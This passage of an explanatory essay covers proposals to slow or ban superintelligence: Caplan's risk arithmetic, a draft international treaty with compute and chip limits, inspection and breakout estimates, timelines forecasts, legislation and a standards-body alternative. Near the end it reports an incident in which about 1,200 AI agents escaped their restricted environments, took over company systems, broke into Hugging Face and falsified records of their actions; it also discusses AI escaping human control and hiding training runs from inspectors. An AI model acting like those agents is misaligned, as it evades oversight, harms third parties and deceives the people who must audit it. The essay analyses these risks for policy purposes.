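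Caplan also offers probabilities, which he admits involve guesswork. He puts the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand at 5 per cent. He lowers this to 0.1 per cent if the number of countries does not fall, and raises it to 25 per cent if only one country remains. If tyranny and catastrophe are equally bad, a world government would have to lower the chance of catastrophe over the thousand years by more than 24.9 percentage points, the difference between the last two figures, to be worth the risk.

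If the chance of catastrophe without a world government were less than about 1 in 3,500 per year, the total chance over a thousand years would be below 24.9 per cent, so even preventing every catastrophe would not be enough to pass the test. If the chance were 1 in 1,000 per year, the total would be about 63 per cent. A world government that cut the yearly risk by two thirds would lower the total to about 28 per cent, a large enough fall to pass even with Caplan's figures.

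Caplan's 25 per cent applies to a world with only one country, so it is a poor guide to the risk from a treaty agency or a union like Deudney's. It also leaves open why the countries united. Bostrom suggested to him that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does, for instance if the alternative were conquest. T₁ would then be lower than T₀, and the authority would reduce both dangers. Caplan replied that a world government would begin as a democracy in any case, and that the danger was what it might become later.

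Caplan thinks people who exaggerate other dangers could bring about the tyranny he fears, but he accepts that a small risk of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity would otherwise be doomed. In a 2008 Econlib blog post, he wrote that he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility.

The same test can show whether a safeguard is worth the delay it causes. In the first invented case, the authority lowers the chance of catastrophe by 6 points and raises the chance of tyranny by 2. Suppose a further safeguard would halve the added risk of tyranny to 1 point, but slow the authority so much that it lowered the chance of catastrophe by only 4 points. The safeguard would be worth adding only if tyranny is more than twice as bad as catastrophe.

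## The proposed ban on superintelligence

In late 2025 tens of thousands of people, many of them AI researchers, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until the public strongly supported building superintelligence and scientists broadly agreed that companies could do so safely. That November, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, set out what such a ban might contain. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has 15 articles of treaty text, with a commentary on each.

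They expect superintelligence built with anything like present methods to escape human control and probably cause human extinction, but they argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify a ban. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if someone builds AI that outperforms people at every task. Nobody has observed such a system, so these figures are informed guesses.

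### Two governments in charge

The draft starts with the United States and China, where companies do most of the leading AI work. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years.

The two governments would form an Executive Council that acts only by consensus. A technical body would run the system day to day, subject to a veto by either government. Its director could change the limits immediately if delay were dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Amendments to the treaty itself would take effect as soon as the Council agreed to them, without waiting for ratification. Once in force, the treaty could therefore change faster than the ozone treaty or the list of chemical weapons.

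Other countries could join but would have no vote unless the Council admitted them. They would still have a strong reason to join, because members would refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making machines to non-members. A country could leave on 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large groups of chips. After it left, members could still use force against it if it worked towards superintelligence.

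The draft does not create a world government. The United States and China could each block or abandon it, as with an ordinary treaty, but it would come much closer to a world government for every other country. Brazil, for example, would have no vote on an amendment that closed its data centres, and would still be bound by the ban if it left. The treaty would still be more equal than the Non-Proliferation Treaty in one respect, because the two leading powers would accept the same limits as other members.

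### Limits on training, chips and research

Nobody can reliably predict what an AI model will be able to do before a company trains it. Scher and colleagues therefore propose limiting the amount of computing used in training, which inspectors can measure. They count it in floating-point operations, each of which is one step of arithmetic.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
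| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Any other run of more than 10²² operations | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Anything smaller | No oversight |

The top limit was already below the amount of computing used to train the leading models of 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about three times the limit. People could keep using existing models, partly because many developers have published their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and no treaty could recall the copies. The separate limit on further training is meant to keep people from greatly improving these models.

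The draft also controls chips. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared building under constant monitoring. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, though private owners could keep them. Sixteen H100s running efficiently need about a week to carry out 10²² operations and two years to carry out 10²⁴, so anyone cheating with one small hidden cluster would progress slowly.

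Chips, like enriched uranium, suit this kind of control because few factories can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a data centre. But China is building its own supply chain, so production may not stay so concentrated.

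The most unusual clauses restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, methods for spreading training across many small sites, and improvements in the design and manufacture of AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. International staff would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to watch many of them.

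### Catching and stopping violators

A member that suspected a secret project could ask for a challenge inspection. The country concerned would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections of their own sites. The draft compensates by giving both governments everything the technical body learns and leaving them free to spy on each other. It also offers whistleblowers asylum. The Soviet biological weapons programme is a good argument for that clause, because foreign governments learned the programme's true size from a defector.

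A country that broke the rules would normally face sanctions and visa bans first. If these failed, any member with credible evidence could take what the draft calls "Protective Actions", such as hacking a training run, seizing chips or bombing a data centre. The member would not need the Council's permission, but the Council would review the action afterwards. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

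This shortens the decision stage and avoids Baruch's quarrel over the veto, but the attacker would judge its own evidence, as the United States did before invading Iraq in 2003. The promise not to retaliate would be weak protection if the violator were the United States or China, because a nuclear power whose data centres had just been bombed might not keep it.

A violator could also move quickly, because the draft leaves existing data centres standing. At the efficiency Scher and colleagues assume for 16 chips, a centre with 100,000 H100s would pass the top limit in less than three hours and reach 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times that limit, in about 12 days. A country accused of cheating would have five days just to explain itself. Superintelligence would presumably take more than one training run, and inspectors at the site might notice the first within hours, but other governments could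 still have only weeks to respond.

Destroying the chips and the factories would lengthen this breakout time to perhaps a decade or more. Scher and colleagues decided against it because they expect monitoring to work and the chips have many harmless uses.

### Which checks are ready

A year before the draft treaty, Scher and Thiergart (2024) asked in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* how two rival governments could check each other's AI projects. They found that most methods needed years of research first, but that inspectors with enough access could often do the same job. The table combines their estimates with the draft treaty's.

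| Check | When it could be ready |
|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips in declared data centres and install cameras | Immediately |
| Intelligence agencies locate the largest data centres | Days or weeks |
| Slower connections between groups of chips, which allow people to use a model but make training inefficient | Soon, with small changes to existing equipment |
| Tamper-resistant devices attached to existing chips | Under two years to design and test, then time to install them |
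| Chips secure enough for inspectors to monitor remotely | Two to five years of development, then further time to make or refit the chips |

Every method on this list is vulnerable to distributed training, in which several small data centres work together on one model, and developers are getting better at it. A country that wanted to hide a large run could divide it among sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small centres as well as the largest ones.

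AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that governments need not wait for new equipment. American and Chinese inspectors could work inside each other's leading AI companies, with permission to read staff messages, computer code and records of what the chips were doing. Many companies already collect such records for their own purposes. Inspectors could then enforce rules that they could not check by counting operations alone, such as a ban on letting AI carry out AI research by itself.

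Inspectors with that much access would learn much more than whether a company was complying, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman found throughout arms control. AI Frontiers answers that the secrets would leak anyway, because employees change jobs and foreign agencies can hack or bribe their way in. That answer is reasonable for training methods but weaker for military data centres, where inspectors might learn what a country's armed forces were planning. The draft treaty would allow less intrusive checks at such sites, but a government with a forbidden project would probably hide it there.

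### How a fixed limit erodes

A limit on computing gets weaker each year even if everyone obeys it, because researchers keep finding training methods that produce a more capable model with the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues assumed that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated that it falls about sixfold in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published a month after the draft.

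The table shows how each rate would change the top limit. The last column gives how long 16 unmonitored H100s would need to produce a model as capable as the best one the limit originally allowed.

| Years since the limit was set | What 10²⁴ operations are worth, at threefold a year | At sixfold a year | Time on 16 chips, at sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁴ | 4 months |
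| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 20 days |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 3 days |

At the sixfold rate, a legal training run would match DeepSeek-V3 after about seven months. After two years, training at the limit would be 36 times as effective as at the start. The technical body would have to lower the limit to about 2.8 × 10²² operations to restore its original effect. A year later, the limit would have to fall below 10²², a level at which the draft requires no oversight.

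The limit on chips would erode in the same way. After two years of sixfold annual gains, governments would have to monitor anything more powerful than half an H100 to ensure that a hidden group still needed two years. That would mean watching ordinary businesses and some private individuals. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

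These are averages, and some improvements help large training runs more than small ones, so 16 chips might do less well than the table suggests. But a single discovery can also do more than the average. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computing about sevenfold by itself. The draft is already a year old, and if the sixfold estimate is right, its top limit would now allow models better than several it was meant to rule out.

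### Whether a research ban would slow the erosion

The draft includes the research clauses because a limit on computing cannot last without them. If a ban cut the yearly gain from sixfold to 20 per cent, the limit would take about 20 years to lose as much force as it would otherwise lose in two. The technical body could then keep up by lowering the limit from time to time.

A ban could plausibly slow progress a great deal. The leading companies employ thousands of specialists and test new ideas on huge numbers of chips, and the ban would end both. It would also stop researchers from publishing their findings, which is how one laboratory's improvements reach the others. Most researchers want a legal career and would presumably move to permitted work.

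Research is much harder to inspect than computing. A few people with ordinary computers might find a better training method, or a different kind of AI that needs far fewer chips. Legislators would also have to define the forbidden research, which is difficult because a method that makes a medical model cheaper to train may do the same for a general one.

Advances in AI have since weakened the plan. Scher and colleagues allowed people to keep running existing models because in August 2025 these did not seem able to contribute much to AI research. By August 2026, Anthropic's Claude models were doing most of the work, under human supervision, in 26 per cent of the company's research tasks, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Inc. Russia attributes these figures to a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute to the prime minister. A country could now use legal models on legal chips to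 look for better training methods. To prevent this, inspectors would have to monitor what people use AI for as well as how they train it, which the draft describes as harder and more invasive.

### The ban's deadline

Scher and colleagues set an earlier deadline than the arrival of superintelligence. They want to stop AI development before anyone builds a system that could take over AI research, because such a system might produce superintelligence within months or a few years.

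The best-known forecasts that advanced AI will arrive soon come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group that published the *AI 2027* scenario. In the spring, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its director Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, all the group's forecasters predicted that AI able to do the work of the best AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed progress. One of them, Eli Lifland, had previously expected such AI in about 2030. The forecasters also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

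The main reason for the change was a report by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, which sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks. Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to help from AI. But Anthropic removed some of the most important evidence from the published version, so outsiders cannot check how well that evidence supports the conclusion.

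Other forecasts give longer timelines. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of an AI that can take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), even people who worry about AI takeover mostly expect the extreme risks in a few years, not a few months. The AI Security Institute thinks progress could accelerate sharply in 2027 but admits it does not know. Shortages of chips and training data could slow progress, as could AI's difficulty interpreting unclear results.

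Suppose Washington and Beijing formally proposed the treaty in January 2027. The next table applies the pace of earlier bans to that date and adds four months for governments to register their chips.

| Pace | Chips registered | Before the end of 2027? | Before the end of 2030? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final round of the 1963 test-ban talks | August 2027 | Yes | Yes |
| Mine Ban Treaty | October 2029 | No | Yes |
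| Median of earlier bans | December 2033 | No | No |

If the short forecasts are right, only a treaty negotiated at the pace of the 1963 talks would be fast enough, and even that might be too late for a system that arrived in the spring. The 1963 talks were quick partly because they followed years of negotiation and left out the tests that required inspection. An AI treaty would have to include inspection, although a ready draft and a small number of parties would help.

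Scher and colleagues also describe a slower route that begins with joint declarations, emergency hotlines and the exchange of confidential information, and adds binding limits later. If each of the three preparatory stages took a year, the treaty would begin in 2030. This route is closer to how rivals have built arms control in the past. It would be fast enough if the longer forecasts are right, but about two years too late if the short ones are.

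The forecasts have moved by years within a few months, so they may well move again. A government that waited for them to settle might still be waiting when the system was built. The times in the table exclude the time a government needs to recognise the danger, and in the autumn of 2026 neither government accepted that it should stop.

### Bills, talks and rules in force

By then, several AI companies had asked for help in slowing down. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay urging the industry to slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within the hour, according to *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams. President Trump rejected the idea the next day, telling a reporter that "whoever wins AI wins."

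| Date | Step | Status |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies ask Washington to support tools for slowing AI development | Petition |
| September 2026 | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduce the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill, not law |
| September 2026 | The United States announces a dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents | Agreement to talk |
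| By October 2026 | More than 30 political leaders back an international AI agency | Appeal |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi Jinping discuss AI in Shenzhen | No agreed limits |
| 30 November 2026 | Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, proposes a "Manchester Compact" | Proposal for 2027 |

The Sanders–Casar bill comes closest to the draft treaty. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain warning traits, and pause advanced development in the meantime. If Congress passed it, it would bind only the United States, and Scher and colleagues estimate that a US-only ban would gain about six months. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has also proposed a bill, but Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law.

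Under Burnham's compact, countries would agree that humans must always keep control of AI. It would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Britain plans to pursue it while chairing the G20 group of large economies in 2027. As described so far, the compact is not a ban. After Shenzhen, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its own account, China said that AI should stay under human control. Both governments could accept that principle and still disagree about what it forbids. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), which summarises an article by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, points to an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027 as the next chance for other countries to press for common limits.

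The rules already in force are national or local and deal with narrower problems. New York's governor ordered a one-year halt to building large data centres. The federal government has shown it can act fast when it sees a threat to national security. After Anthropic's model Mythos showed an exceptional ability to break into computer systems, the government used export controls to bar foreigners from using it and another Anthropic model, Fable 5. The company had to switch both off. Those controls restricted who could use existing models, but no government has a binding rule against building more capable ones.

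### Whether rivals would agree to stop

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues for a worldwide ban in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion. Arms control has always rested on the assumption that people decide when to use a weapon. But a superintelligent system would pursue goals of its own, and its makers do not know how to ensure those goals are harmless. Research on controlling AI is falling further behind research on making it more powerful. Miotti argues that export controls and voluntary safety tests do not address this problem and that only a ban would.

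Some researchers hope that AI will solve the control problem, in which case a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues reply that a system clever enough to solve it might already be dangerous, while a weaker one might fail. They would keep the ban for decades if necessary and lift it only after researchers had a record of solving such problems over several years.

Opponents of a treaty mostly object on political grounds. The R Street Institute, a free-market American think tank, argues that states would not comply. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* makes a related argument about a more modest plan, in which the few countries able to build the most advanced AI would slow down together once it reached agreed levels of risk. Governments increasingly connect AI with military strength and even survival. The United States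 would not accept a freeze without proof that China was observing it, and China would not stop while American companies were ahead.

AI Frontiers answers the first half of that objection by suggesting that inspectors inside the companies could supply the proof, so neither government would have to trust the other. The second half is harder to answer, because a freeze preserves whatever lead exists on the day it starts, and inspection doesn't change that. The same dispute over who should stop first, and from what position, was a major reason the 1946 talks failed.

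Supporters of a ban think that this gets the incentives wrong, because a country that built an uncontrollable system would destroy itself along with its rivals. In Coe and Vaynman's model, G is what a country gains by cheating and acquiring the forbidden weapon. If both governments believed that superintelligence would destroy whoever built it, G would be negative, and neither would want to cheat even if inspections were poor. If either believed that it could control the system, G would be enormous, since the winner might dominate the world. The treaty's chances therefore depend more on whether a few leaders believe they could control superintelligence than on the quality of the inspectors.

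Some evidence suggests that the two governments' views could converge. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* argues that China will face much the same incentives as the United States once its own models can do serious damage, and cites a report that Beijing was considering limits on advanced models, including on the release of their weights. But the great powers have always found it easiest to agree on keeping a technology away from other people, and a government that stops companies from publishing a dangerous model can still use it in secret and pay for a better one.

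Scher and colleagues also answer the objection that a ban would invite tyranny. They accept that a government could abuse the power to track chips and question researchers, but they consider having no ban worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling the first superintelligence.

### A standards body instead

Robert Trager, who earlier proposed standing bodies for emerging technologies in general, now sees little hope of a binding treaty on the pace of AI in the near future. *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (Trager, 2026), the Greek version of an article in Foreign Affairs, proposes an international organisation to set safety standards for AI. It begins with an incident from the spring of 2026, when about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from their restricted environments, took over part of the company's computer systems and broke into Hugging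 Face, a large library of AI models. The agents also falsified the records of their actions.

His model is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries created by a summit declaration in 1989 to combat money laundering. It judges whether each country regulates its banks properly, but does not inspect the banks itself. It puts countries that fall short on a grey or black list, which makes banks elsewhere wary of doing business there. About 200 countries and territories now apply its standards.

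An AI body could work similarly, according to Actualno's *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*, a Bulgarian summary of the article. Countries would write its standards into their own laws and trade in AI technology only with others that did the same. The standards would ban models that posed serious biological risks or threatened vital infrastructure, require outside safety tests, and impose strict supervision on AI that builds better AI. No foreign inspectors would enter a company. Trager thinks governments could set the body up within months. An earlier version by Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) would also have let countries restrict exports of specialised chips to countries that did not qualify.

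The proposal gains most of its speed by avoiding ratification and inspection, which delayed many past bans. It would still depend on national regulators, so a government that wanted to race to build superintelligence could approve its own companies' work. Trade penalties would put real pressure on a small country but much less on the United States or China, because countries that imposed them would cut themselves off from the best AI and many of the chips.

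LaForge and Orr think that other countries have more power than this suggests. If India, Japan, Brazil, the European Union and others opened their combined markets only to companies that passed independent tests, even American companies would have a strong reason to comply. That would work for products, but the AI Security Institute warns that companies increasingly use their strongest models inside their own laboratories for months before releasing them, and may never sell some of them. A company could use such a model to build the next one without access to anyone's market.

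Supporters of a ban could fairly object that a standards body would not stop the race. Trager replies that it could prepare for stricter measures later. If it trained testers and got regulators used to sharing information about incidents, a later treaty would take less time to put into practice. But a standards body would not give inspectors a right of entry or a count of the world's chips, and on Scher and colleagues' schedule the count alone would take four months after a treaty came into force.
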